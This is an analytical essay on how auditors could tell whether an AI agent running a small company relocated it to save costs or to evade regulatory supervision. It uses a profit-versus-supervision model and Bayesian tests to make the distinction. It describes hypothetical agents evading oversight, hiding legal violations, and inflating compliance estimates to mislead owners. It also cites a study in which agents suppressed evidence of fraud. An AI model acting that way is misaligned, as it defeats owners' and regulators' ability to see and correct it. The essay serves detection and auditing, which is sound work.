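Economists have studied whether strict environmental rules drive production to laxer countries. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), a review of this research by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, found that such rules can have small adverse effects on trade, jobs and plant location in the short run, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. Transport costs, closeness to customers, the quality of local workers and the money already sunk in existing plants mattered more.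 Most of these factors matter little or not at all to a company that sells software from rented servers. An auditor may therefore learn little about how often such a company would move for lax rules from the finding that factories rarely do.

### Data

Copying data to another country takes minutes and costs little, so the main expense is legal work. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may freely send personal data outside the European Economic Area only if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects data adequately. Otherwise, the company normally needs safeguards such as standard contract clauses approved by the Commission. Since the EU Court of Justice's 2020 *Schrems II* judgment, a company using these clauses must also check whether the destination's laws, such as those on surveillance, would prevent the clauses from protecting the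 data. The GDPR allows exceptions, such as when the people concerned give explicit consent, but regulators interpret them narrowly.

Ordinary reasons for moving data include cheaper storage, faster service for nearby customers and customers' demands about where their records stay. Moving data mainly changes which country's police, courts and officials can reach the machines directly. If the dentists' software company kept its office in Germany, the German authority could still order it to produce records or to stop sending data abroad. But the authority could no longer send inspectors to the server room, and it would depend on the company, or on a foreign regulator with four employees, for access.

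The dental practices would also have records of the move. They decide what their patients' data is used for, and the software company only handles it for them, so the GDPR lets the company send the data outside the EU only on the practices' documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires the transfer. An auditor can therefore ask the practices what the agent told them and when, and the agent cannot easily alter their records. If the practices heard nothing, the company probably broke the law, though it could have done so through carelessness as easily as from a wish to hide the move.

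### Compute

A company that rents its computing from a cloud provider can often move it by choosing another region in a menu and copying its files. A company that builds its own data centres has to obtain land, permits, a large supply of electricity and chips, which can take years. Both usually move because of the price of electricity and hardware, how soon capacity is available, and the distance to users. The move leaves a record in invoices and changed account settings if the company rents, and in power contracts, building permits and shipping papers if it builds.

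Moving compute changes which country's courts can seize the machines and, if the company owns them, which energy, planning and pollution laws apply. It does not necessarily change who supervises the provider. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider that receives a valid US order must hand over data it controls, even if the server is abroad. Export controls also limit where advanced AI chips can go. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that taking controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if the owner keeps them.

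| What moves | Law that changes | Supervision that usually survives | Ordinary reasons | Cost of moving | Records left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Rights and duties among owners, managers and the company | Regulators where the company operates or sells | Predictable law, fewer lawsuits, lower fees | Low with one owner, higher if listed | Certificates, minutes, shareholder votes |
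| Operations | Employment, licensing, pollution and local tax law | Regulators of the markets where it sells | Wages, staff, rent, customers | High for a factory, low for a software firm | Leases, payrolls, permits |
| Data | Direct access by local officials and courts | Data-protection authorities where the company or its customers are | Price, speed, customers' demands | Little for copying, more for legal work | Transfer contracts, customers' instructions, access logs |
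| Compute | Power to seize machines, and energy, planning and pollution law for owners | Export controls and the law governing the provider | Electricity, hardware prices, available capacity | Low if rented, very high if built | Invoices, account settings, permits, export papers |

### The turbines in Southaven

A dispute in Mississippi shows how hard it can be to classify a choice of site, even when the documents are public and people made the decision. Elon Musk's company xAI powers its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation suing xAI, the plant belongs to a Wyoming company with its main office in Texas. That company's parent, xAI, is incorporated in Nevada and has its main office in California.

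xAI asked the regulator before the turbines in the lawsuit started running. The head of the air division at Mississippi's environmental agency replied by letter on 29 July 2025, four days after receiving xAI's e-mail. In the letter, *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (Whitlock, 2025), he wrote that the turbines needed no permit provided that each stayed on a trailer and was on the site for less than twelve months. He also implored the company to keep emissions low because of the area's existing air quality.

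The NAACP alleges that the company then installed 27 turbines between August and December 2025, with the potential to emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides. The threshold for a major source is 250 tons a year. The NAACP argues that the federal Clean Air Act requires a permit for a plant of this size, and that federal rules count even a vehicle-mounted turbine as stationary. By June 2026 the number of turbines had grown to 57, according to NAACP court filings reported by the Mississippi Free Press (2026).

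xAI ran turbines without permits in Memphis, where protests led it to seek permits for some of them. It then put more turbines across the state line, where the agency exempted them. This can be read as regulatory arbitrage, as Aguilar (2026) does in a student essay, *Addressing Regulatory Arbitrage in the AI Supply Chain*. Our Tupelo reported that in July 2026 the agency let 13 turbines run past their original twelve-month limit, three of them for up to five months longer.

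On the other reading, xAI needed electricity quickly, put a power plant near its data centre, asked the regulator what the law required and relied on the answer. It also applied for a permit to run 41 turbines, which the state's permit board approved, according to the Mississippi Free Press. In a statement quoted by News From The States, the company says it is quickly removing the mobile turbines as permanent power becomes available. Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department has sided with the company, arguing that the lawsuit threatens national security because the data centres support military operations.

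xAI asked the court to dismiss the case on the ground that the NAACP had no legal standing to sue, according to Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). In October 2026 the court rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the case and then xAI's, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by lawyers for the plaintiffs. Denying a motion to dismiss lets a lawsuit continue and is not a final judgment on whether the company broke the law.

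The Clean Air Act applies in both states, so xAI could not escape it by crossing the state line, but the move changed which officials would first interpret it. The agency's letter proves that xAI sought an exemption, but it does not establish why xAI chose Southaven, which was also close to the data centre. To learn why, an auditor would need to see which other sites xAI considered and what it expected regulators there to say.

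### Rules that follow the customer

Some laws apply because of where the customers are, so a company cannot escape them by moving itself. The EU's AI Act covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, whatever country they are in. It also covers providers and users outside the EU when the system's output is used inside the EU. The GDPR covers a company outside the EU that processes the data of people in the EU when offering them goods or services or monitoring their behaviour there.

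Suppose the dentists' software company moved its incorporation, operations, data and compute to another continent but kept its German customers. If its software used AI to sort their invoices, the AI Act would apply, although it would probably impose few duties on this modest use. The dental practices would remain subject to the GDPR and would have to bind the company by contract to protect their data. The company could be sure of escaping these rules only by giving up its German customers, which would cost far more than the fifth it saved on hosting.

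A law can apply to a company even when the authorities cannot enforce it. A German authority that fines a company with no office, staff or bank account in Europe may never collect the money. It might instead put pressure on the practices, which it can reach and which have their own duties. So when a company moves but keeps its customers, an auditor should ask whether the old rules still apply and whether anyone can still enforce them.

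### How companies and regulators respond to each other

A regulator that can no longer see what a company is doing can change its rules. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in which governments and companies take turns. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies choose whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. Finally, a company may leave the market. In this model, evasion means failing to comply with a rule for any reason, which is different from evading oversight.

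In this model, companies comply when evading would cost them more or when they fear a tougher response later. Suppose that following German rules costs the dentists' software company €20,000 a year, and that serving the same customers from abroad without following them costs €5,000. The company loses another €60,000 if the German regulator pursues it. Evading saves €15,000 but risks €60,000, so it costs less on average only if the probability of being pursued is below one in four. A henchman would make this calculation, whereas a law-following agent would consider only complying or leaving the market.

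Lancieri and colleagues extend the game to many countries and describe four possible results. Countries may keep different rules and tolerate some arbitrage, or they may agree on common rules. One large market's rules may spread because companies find it cheaper to make a single product, as when Apple adopted the USB-C charger worldwide after the EU required it. Or rules may diverge so far that companies need a separate product for each country. Lancieri and colleagues expect something close to this last result, with countries insisting on their own rules for computing and training data but cooperating in other areas.

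They also note that companies can influence regulators, and claim that technology firms captured Ireland's privacy regulator to prevent enforcement of the GDPR. If that is right, a company can get lenient enforcement even while it remains subject to the same strict law. Critics of xAI allege that this also happened in Mississippi.

The model does not estimate how often companies choose each course. It also treats a company as a single player with one interest. In an AI-operated company, the agent might leave a market that the owner would have paid to stay in, and the model cannot represent that disagreement.

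### Whether AI makes companies more mobile

Managers, headquarters and staff have so far tied companies to a place. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that AI will loosen these ties, much as the shipping container did for manufacturing. If AI agents do more of a company's work, the company can move more of its labour between data centres and choose a country for its cheap electricity, available computing and friendly rules. The article concedes that laboratories, specialised equipment and practical know-how will still hold some work in place.

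In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) predicted that companies would split AI businesses among countries as the rich split their fortunes among shell companies. He compared this to the "flags of convenience" under which shipowners register vessels in Panama or Liberia while running them from elsewhere. He reasoned that this should be even easier with software than with ships, which are huge and easy to track. He wrote that the best AI systems then belonged to large firms with much to lose, but expected smaller and cheaper models to spread.

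AI may also make it cheaper to choose a jurisdiction. A firm with five customers cannot pay lawyers to compare the rules of thirty countries, as a large company can. An agent could compare them in an hour and fill in the forms, perhaps with mistakes. Jurisdiction shopping might then become common among companies that could never afford it before. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have measured whether companies with AI agents move more often.

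By contrast, Redwood Research concludes that the companies developing the most advanced AI would struggle to escape the US government's influence by moving abroad. They would have to take their chips, staff, money and intellectual property with them. The president could use export controls to keep the chips from leaving. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, he could also block transactions involving foreign interests if he finds an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. Neither step needs a vote in Congress.

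The company also could not leave quietly. Redwood Research notes that smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a leading AI company would need to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of employees. If it abandoned its American assets, it would lose most of its computing power, and the government could press chipmakers not to supply it with more. Banks that do business in the United States would also refuse to deal with it. Redwood Research expects the government to use these powers even against a move to an allied country, and concludes that such companies cannot credibly threaten to leave to fend off regulation.

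Much of this is a forecast of what a future government would do. The Redwood Research analysis found no good estimate of where every leading company's computing is, although most of the big American cloud providers' data centres are in the United States. A president who disliked AI regulation might have little reason to stop a company from leaving to avoid it. Still, the practical obstacles to leaving are large, and the chips, at least, would be hard to replace under any government.

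Inference Magazine's argument applies to a small company that rents everything it uses, such as the dentists' software company, which owns no chips and would attract no attention from the White House. Redwood Research's argument applies to the developers of the most advanced models. But a small company may depend on one of those developers. If the dentists' agent runs on a model that an American developer provides over the internet, US authorities can still reach the developer wherever its customer moves, and the developer may keep usage logs or cut off the service. A company that ran a freely downloadable model on rented servers abroad would not depend on a developer in this way, though it would still need a bank and paying customers.

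## Why obedient profit-seeking and evasion leave similar records

The agent that moved the dentists' software company out of Germany may have been obediently seeking profit, carrying out evasion at the owner's direction, or engaging in evasion on its own initiative. In all three cases, it would request quotes, sign a contract abroad, copy the data and cancel the German servers, so the ledger, the contract and the public filings could be identical.

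The explanations differ mainly in what the agent would have done in other circumstances. An obedient profit-seeker would have stayed if Germany had been cheaper. An agent working for an evasive owner would have left even if the move had cost the company money, but would have stayed if the owner had dropped the idea. An agent evading for its own aims would also have left at a loss, and might only have become more discreet if the owner had objected. None of these circumstances arose, so the company has no records of how the agent would have acted in them.

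Ordinary companies also choose arbitrage when it costs less than complying, as in the regulatory game described by Lancieri and colleagues. An AI agent told to make a profit would probably do the same.

Vague instructions make obedient profit-seeking and evasion harder to tell apart. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) treats this as a principal-agent problem, which arises when a person delegates a task to someone who knows more about it and may want something different. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform, which unstated limits apply, and when it must ask for consent.

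An instruction to run the dentists' software company at a profit has the same gap, since it does not say whether the agent may save money by choosing a weaker regulator. An agent that wrongly assumes it may do so has misread its instructions, and one sentence from the owner should correct the mistake. An agent with an aim of its own might respond to that sentence by looking for another way to achieve that aim.

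### A model of the choice

A small model makes the difficulty more exact. Suppose the agent gives each possible place *j* a value and picks the place with the highest:

V_j = π_j − λs_j

Here π is the company's yearly profit after all costs, including the cost of moving, and s is the amount of supervision, from 0 (the authorities see nothing) to 1 (they see everything). The parameter λ is the profit the agent would give up to go from complete supervision to none. An obedient profit-seeker has a λ of zero. The figures below are illustrative, with profit in tens of thousands of euros. Home is Germany, X is the country whose data-protection office has four employees, and Y is a third country with a well-staffed regulator.

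| Place | Profit π | Supervision s | Value if λ = 0 | Value if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 10.0 | 0.9 | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| X | 10.6 | 0.3 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| Y | 10.4 | 0.8 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| X after a price rise | 10.1 | 0.3 | 10.1 | 9.5 |

At the original prices, the obedient agent chooses X because it earns the most there. An agent with a λ of 2, which would pay €20,000 a year to escape supervision entirely, also chooses X, as does an agent with any other λ above −0.4. (A negative λ means the agent would pay to be supervised.) The choice of X therefore rules out only agents with a λ below −0.4.

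Suppose that hosting prices in X rise and the profit there falls to 10.1. The obedient agent chooses Y, while the agent with a λ of 2 still chooses X. An agent that chooses X gives up 0.3 of profit, or €3,000 a year, and has 0.5 less supervision than in Y, so its λ must be at least 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The €3,000 is the price paid for less supervision, which is the profit a company gives up by choosing a less supervised place over a more profitable, better supervised one.

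In this model, choosing the country with the weakest regulator is good evidence that an agent wants to avoid supervision only if another country would have been more profitable. If three countries are equally profitable, the choice is a borderline case, because an agent choosing at random would pick the one with the weakest regulator one time in three.

Choosing Y after the price rise does not prove that an agent is obedient either. An agent with a λ of 0.5 would also choose Y, because €3,000 is slightly more than it would pay for the difference. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a more general version. Good behaviour in a limited set of tests shows only that an agent belongs to a group that behaves alike in those tests, and some members may behave differently elsewhere.

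The preference that λ measures could also be either the owner's or the AI's. An owner willing to pay €3,000 a year to be rid of inspectors could tell the agent to choose X, and the ledger would show the same loss. A move that loses money is evidence against obedient profit-seeking, but the auditor needs the owner's instructions to tell whether the owner or the AI chose to evade.

### Savings that depend on going unseen

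Profit after all costs can hide an evasive motive. Suppose the dentists' software company keeps patients' invoices longer than the law allows, and the fine for this in both X and Y is €10,000, or 1.0 in the table's units. Before fines, the company would earn 10.65 in X and 10.8 in Y. X's regulator has a 5 per cent chance of noticing the violation in a given year, so the expected fine there is 0.05. Y's regulator has a 40 per cent chance, so the expected fine is 0.4. Subtracting these fines gives the table's profits of 10.6 in X and 10.4 in Y.

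An agent with a λ of zero puts no value on being unobserved for its own sake. It would still choose X, and its spreadsheet would correctly show a higher expected profit there. But X is more profitable only because its regulator is less likely to notice the violation, which appears in the model as a saving. The agent has therefore moved the company to a place where its wrongdoing will probably stay hidden.

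An agent whose profit depends on breaking the law is closer to an AI henchman than to an obedient profit-seeker. Whether it is also misaligned depends on whether its owner would approve of the lawbreaking.

An auditor can correct for undetected violations by recalculating the profit in each place as if the authorities noticed every violation. With the full fine in both places, the company would earn 9.65 in X and 9.8 in Y, so moving to X would lower its profit by 0.15 instead of raising it by 0.2. This correction works only if the auditor knows about the violation, and the move may have made the violation harder to discover. The auditor should also leave out burdens that X's law does not impose. If the law that applies in X allows longer storage, the company saves money there openly, through ordinary regulatory arbitrage.

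*I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports that, in an invented scenario, AI agents told to maximise a company's profit suppressed evidence of fraud and violent crime in most instances. The agents did this to protect the company, so a profit goal may be enough to make an agent hide things from the authorities.

### What behaviour can reveal about goals

Computer scientists have studied the general form of the auditor's problem for decades. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) found that a large set of reward functions can fit the same behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. They suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as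 much as possible.

That suggestion would be a poor rule for an auditor, though it may help a machine learn a skill by watching an expert, which was one of its intended uses. At the original prices, X beats Y by 0.2 for an agent with a λ of zero and by 1.2 for one with a λ of 2, and the gap grows as λ rises. An auditor who followed the rule would conclude that the agent badly wanted to escape supervision, even though the obedient agent made the same choice.

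Observing the agent in more than one setting works better. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about an agent's goal. Some is harmless, such as whether the agent counts its reward in dollars or cents. The rest arises because two different goals can produce the same behavior in one setting. They prove that an observer who can freely choose the settings can remove the second kind with a few experiments. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that two settings are typically enough if they differ in the right way.

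The price rise in X provides a second setting of this kind, because two agents that had behaved identically respond to it differently. But an auditor cannot set the price of hosting in a foreign country, and may have only one move to examine. Without a test designed to tell such agents apart, the auditor has to hope that prices happened to change in a way that reveals the difference.

Amin and Singh also assume that the agent always chooses the best action for its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe behaviour as the product of a goal and a planner, the procedure that turns the goal into actions, and prove that any goal can produce any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. An agent that chooses X after the price rise could therefore be competent with a λ of at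 least 0.6, or obedient but bad at arithmetic. Formally, it could even have the goal of being supervised and a planner that always picks the worst place for that goal.

The last explanation is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simpler explanations does not rule it out. Reversing both the goal and the planner gives the same behaviour as the sensible explanation and takes hardly any longer to describe. Observing the agent in more settings does not necessarily help either, since it could be using the same bad planner in all of them.

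People nevertheless judge each other's goals every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that these cannot come from observation alone. An auditor must also make such assumptions, for example that an agent able to keep a company's books can tell which of two prices is lower. The auditor can at least check whether that assumption fits the agent's other decisions. If the agent found the cheapest courier, insurer and payroll service, bad arithmetic probably doesn't explain why it chose an expensive host.

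A false belief is harder to exclude. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem from an agent's goals to its model of the world, which observers can also identify only in part. An agent that chose X after the price rise might have been using last month's price list, on which X still earned 10.6. The lost profit is evidence of a high λ only if the agent knew about the loss, so the auditor needs to find out which quotations the agent had read before signing.

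### Why many goals favour less interference

When behaviour is this ambiguous, the auditor's conclusion depends heavily on how common a positive λ was in the first place. The thesis of instrumental convergence suggests that it could be common even among agents with harmless goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running, keeps that goal and has plenty of resources.

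*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) applies this reasoning to human oversight. For an agent that treats its goal as settled, people's power to revoke the goal is a permanent risk. The risk lowers the agent's expected success at nearly any goal, so the agent has some reason to reduce it. Clark describes this as a discount that does not depend on the goal, and it works much like λs in the model.

The argument seems to cover profit as well, though this is an inference from Clark's general claim. An agent devoted to its owner's profit might want to avoid a regulator who could shut the company down, or even an owner who could order it to stop caring about profit. If it acted on that wish, and its owner would reject the aim of avoiding correction, it would be misaligned even though its original goal was exactly what the owner had asked for. A harmless goal therefore does not guarantee a λ of zero.

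A mathematical result provides some support for the thesis. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) illustrates it with an agent that can enter a room on its left, enter a room on its right or shut itself down for good. The right-hand room leaves the agent more power over later events than the left-hand room, and shutdown leaves it none. Most reward functions rank the right-hand room above the left-hand one, and both above shutdown. That is a majority of all possible reward functions, but developers train their agents towards particular ones. The result therefore does not establish what share of real agents would avoid shutdown, let alone what share would avoid a data-protection office.

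Philosophers disagree about how much follows from such results. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reports that Gallow and Thorstad found the existing arguments for power-seeking inadequate, but defends a limited version of the claim. Tarsney argues that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that often nobody can tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. Moving to X might bring less supervision but also less reliable electricity and fewer customers, and whether this increases the agent's power overall depends on its goals. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power than about agents without one, such as an agent that sells bookkeeping software.

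Stronger conclusions about an agent's behavior need stronger assumptions about its goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that many goals would suffer badly in a global catastrophe. An agent might find it useful to keep running but still have good reason not to cause a catastrophe to do so, unless it places no value on things like human welfare or other goals outweigh them. Similarly, an agent that values its owner's trust risks losing that trust by hiding from inspectors, since the owner may find out.

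Clark accepts several limits too. An agent can have a reason to keep its human overseers if it is unsure of its goal or expects them to correct its mistakes. The argument also gives the direction of the incentive but not its size. If λ were only 0.05, an agent would give up no more than €250 a year to be in X instead of Y, and few audits would detect that. The incentive may also be weak because a data-protection office can fine the company but is unlikely to replace the agent. The owner can replace it wherever the servers are.

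### How much a move should raise suspicion

Since several explanations usually fit the evidence, an auditor can give each a probability instead of choosing one. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) does this for language models by calculating how probable different reward functions are given a model's answers. A wide spread of probabilities means that many reward functions still fit. An auditor can similarly use Bayes' rule to estimate how likely it is that a company that relocates is misaligned, based on how common misalignment was to begin with and how often aligned and misaligned companies make such moves.

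Nobody has measured these rates for AI-operated companies, so the following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose that 2 per cent of AI-operated companies have a misaligned agent, and that 60 per cent of those companies move to a less supervised place within five years, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Of 10,000 companies, 200 have a misaligned agent and 120 of those move. Of the other 9,800, 2,940 move. The probability that a company that moved has a misaligned agent is therefore

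120 / (120 + 2,940) ≈ 4 per cent

A move doubles the probability that a company is run by a misaligned agent, but only to about 4 per cent. An authority that investigated every move would spend nearly all its time on companies whose agents are not misaligned.

Moves that reduce profit are rarer than profitable ones and are stronger evidence of misalignment. Suppose that 30 per cent of the 200 companies with misaligned agents knowingly give up profit to reach a less supervised place, and that only 1 per cent of the 9,800 others appear to do so, mostly by mistake. Of the 158 companies that make such a move, 60 would have misaligned agents. The probability of misalignment after such a move is therefore about 38 per cent, which is less than even but would justify a much closer look.

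The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. The ratio is 2 for a move of any kind (60 divided by 30) and 30 for a costly move (30 divided by 1). The absence of a costly move is much weaker evidence in the other direction, because most misaligned agents do not make one. It lowers the probability of misalignment only from 2 per cent to about 1.4 per cent.

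These results are sensitive to the assumptions. If 5 per cent of the other companies make costly moves by mistake, instead of 1 per cent, the probability after such a move falls from 38 to about 11 per cent. If mistakes stay at 1 per cent but only one company in a thousand has a misaligned agent, it falls to about 3 per cent. An auditor who does not know how often well-behaved agents overpay for hosting cannot judge how suspicious an overpayment is.

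Suppose also that 5 per cent of the 9,800 companies without misaligned agents, or 490, have owners who would pay to escape supervision, and that 30 per cent of these, or about 147, make a costly move. About 93 of the remaining 9,310 make one by mistake. The 60 companies with misaligned agents are then only a fifth of the 300 that made a costly move, and owner-directed evasion is the most likely explanation.

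Costly moves by the same company are rarely independent evidence of misalignment. If one such move multiplies the odds of misalignment by 30, treating two as independent would multiply them by 900 and raise the probability to about 95 per cent. That calculation is valid only if, under each explanation, one costly move does not make another more likely. But an obedient agent with an outdated price list will overpay in March and again in June. The first move can also cause the second, for example because backups are easier to manage near the main servers.

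Suppose half of the well-behaved companies that make one costly mistake repeat it because nobody corrects the cause, while 60 per cent of the companies with misaligned agents make a second costly move. Then 36 companies with misaligned agents and 49 others have made two costly moves. The probability of misalignment rises from 38 to about 42 per cent, far short of 95. A second move would be stronger evidence if circumstances had changed since the first, for example if the owner had given the agent a correct price list and it still chose X.

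If a hundred companies run copies of one AI model and all of them move to X in the same week, their agents probably share the same habits and mistakes, so an auditor should treat those moves as little more than one observation of the model.

### Whether cheap compliance removes the excuse

AI may make it much cheaper to follow rules. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect future AI systems to do many compliance tasks cheaply and with little help, including testing products, compiling reports and telling regulators about incidents. They cite the law professor Paul Ohm, who expects AI to bring compliance costs close to zero. One could object that the auditor's problem will then disappear, because a company that still leaves for a weaker regulator could no longer claim to be saving those costs.

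An AI-operated company might be among the first to benefit, because the agent that runs it could do the paperwork. Suppose paperwork accounts for 0.3 of the company's costs in Y and 0.05 in X, and the agent learns to do it at no cost. At the original prices, profit rises to 10.7 in Y and 10.65 in X. An obedient agent would now choose Y, and choosing X would imply a λ of at least 0.1. The objection is therefore partly right, because choosing X used to be almost no evidence about the agent and is now slightly suspicious.

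However, O'Keefe and Frazier expect higher costs to remain after automation than Ohm does. They distinguish administrative costs, such as producing documents, from substantive costs, such as redesigning a product to meet a standard. Software can fill in a form about a product's safety far more easily than it can make the product safe. Regulation also has opportunity costs, because a company could have earned something from the money and effort it spends on compliance. And if X is more profitable because of low taxes or cheap electricity, cheaper paperwork does not remove that advantage.

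By leaving Germany, the dentists' software company escaped a €6,000 supervision fee that automation could not reduce. Automation would make the €14,000 security test cheaper only if the law let software carry it out. The company could therefore still cite the fee and the test to justify the move, while also escaping the log requests. Cheap compliance rules out this justification only when a company leaves solely to escape duties that have become cheap.

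A proposal by O'Keefe and Frazier could create such cases. Under their "automatability triggers", a rule takes effect only once AI has brought the cost of complying with it below a set level. If Germany adopted a logging rule on these terms, a company that left to avoid it could not plausibly claim to have saved more than that amount, unless its own costs were unusually high. Auditors could then compare that amount with the cost of the move, although O'Keefe and Frazier propose the triggers for a different purpose, to reduce the risk of regulating AI too early.

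Automation also makes moving cheaper, so an obedient agent might relocate its company to save a few hundred euros. If 60 per cent of companies without misaligned agents moved for such reasons, the same share as in the misaligned group, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1 and a move alone would not be evidence of misalignment. Costly moves could still become stronger evidence.

The agent may also be the source of the compliance cost estimate. An agent that wanted to leave Germany could tell its owner that answering the regulator would take hundreds of hours, and an owner who had never dealt with a regulator might believe it. The owner or the auditor could ask a different AI system, preferably one built on another model, to estimate the same work. This second estimate should be inexpensive if AI can now automate compliance at low cost.

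## Tests that separate cost-saving from evasion

An auditor can check one of the agent's figures against a second estimate, or go further by rebuilding the whole decision, examining the agent's other choices, or offering it a new choice. Six of these broader tests follow from the model of profit and supervision, in which λ measures how much profit an agent would give up to avoid supervision. Tax authorities and economists use similar methods on people and ordinary companies. Nobody appears to have tried them on an AI-operated company, so their error rates there are unknown.

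Suppose the owner of the dentists' software company hires an auditor a year after the move. The agent had moved the company from Germany to X, and the other serious candidate was Y, which is better supervised.

### The price paid for less supervision

The auditor starts with the agent's own spreadsheet, which compares the three countries.

| Euros per year | Germany | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | 50,000 | 40,000 | 43,000 |
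| Supervision fee and security test | 20,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Migration, spread over three years | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Legal work on data transfers | 0 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Profit lost through slower service | 0 | 7,000 | 0 |
| Total of these costs | 70,000 | 64,000 | 66,000 |
| Profit | 100,000 | 106,000 | 104,000 |

On these figures, X was the right choice. The auditor then checks each line against documents the agent had before it signed, and removes any saving that depends on an undetected violation. Most lines are correct, but the agent entered €8,000 a year for the legal work in X when three law firms had quoted €11,000, €13,000 and €15,000. With the middle quotation, the profit in X is €101,000, so the company gave up €3,000 a year by not choosing Y. As in the model, that implies a λ of at least 0.6. With the lowest and highest quotations, the loss is €1,000 and €5,000 a year, and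 the minimum λ is 0.2 and 1.

The owner could easily have missed this, because even at €101,000 the company earns more than it did in Germany, and its accounts show a saving. To find out how much the company paid for less supervision, the auditor has to calculate what it would have cost to operate in the places the agent turned down.

An AI agent that obediently seeks profit should pay extra for less supervision only by mistake, and its mistakes should favour strict and lenient jurisdictions about equally. An agent that is evading supervision, whether on its owner's instructions or its own initiative, should pay extra when it has to. An agent that pays nothing extra may still be evading supervision, since the lenient jurisdiction may also be the cheapest.

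Tax authorities do a similar calculation when one company in a group sells to another. The group can set a price that moves its profit to a country with low taxes, so the authority estimates the price two independent companies would have agreed on. The most direct way, according to the OECD's transfer pricing guidelines (2022), is the comparable uncontrolled price method, which compares the group's price with the price in a similar sale between independent companies. The sales are comparable if no difference between them could materially affect the price, or if the authority can correct for the differences with reasonable accuracy.

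That correction can take some work. In one of the OECD's examples, a company charges an affiliate $80 a ton for 1,000 tons of a product and an independent buyer $100 a ton for 500 tons. The lower price might shift profit to the affiliate, or it might be an ordinary discount for a larger order, so the tax authority has to research typical discounts. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2015) also allows comparison with similar sales, because identical ones "can rarely be located".

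The best comparison for a relocation is the choice of a company that had no reason to avoid inspectors. The auditor could find out where other small bookkeeping firms keep their data and what they pay, adjusting for data volume and contract length. If several of these firms considered both countries and chose X, the agent's choice would seem much less odd.

Under the OECD guidelines, the method often produces a range of prices that are about equally reliable. An authority should accept any price inside the range, and a company whose price falls outside it may argue that the range is wrong. By that standard the agent's choice needs explaining, because X is €1,000 worse than Y even with the lowest quotation, although there are only three quotations. The guidelines also warn against hindsight. If legal fees in X had doubled after the agent signed, the increase would not be evidence of why it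 chose X.

The €3,000 could still have an innocent explanation. The agent's log shows it opened all three quotations four days before signing, but it may have copied the €8,000 from an older estimate and forgotten to update it. Or it may have valued something it left out of the spreadsheet. If Y's host had two long outages the year before, €3,000 might be a fair price for reliability.

### Places that cost the same

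The auditor can also look for decisions in which two places cost about the same but differed in supervision. An obedient profit-seeker has no reason to prefer the less supervised one, whereas an evading agent does, whoever it is evading for. Because the agent gives up almost nothing by acting on that preference, the test can detect even a weak one. A λ of 0.05 is too small to show up in a rebuilt spreadsheet, but an agent with that λ would choose X every time the costs of X and Y were within €200 of each other.

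The auditor first has to score each country's level of supervision, using facts such as the number of inspectors and how often they request records. The auditor then counts how often the agent chose the less supervised country and compares this with chance. An auditor who scored the countries after seeing the agent's choices could produce almost any pattern.

Since the move, the dentists' agent has bought five other services, including e-mail and backup storage, for which prices in two countries were within €200 a year of each other. It chose the less supervised country four times. An agent that tossed a coin would have about a 19 per cent chance of choosing that country at least four times, so the result is only mildly suspicious.

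The evidence becomes weaker still when the auditor looks at the contracts. Two of the four services came from the host in X, where the company already had an account and could start the same day. Without those two, the agent chose the less supervised country in two cases out of three, and random choice would produce two or more half the time. Services with equal prices can also differ in many other ways, such as connection speed or whether support staff speak German. A longer record would help. If the agent had chosen the less supervised country in 15 of 20 genuine ties, chance alone would produce that many or more only about 2 per cent of the time.

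### When a lenient place tightens its rules

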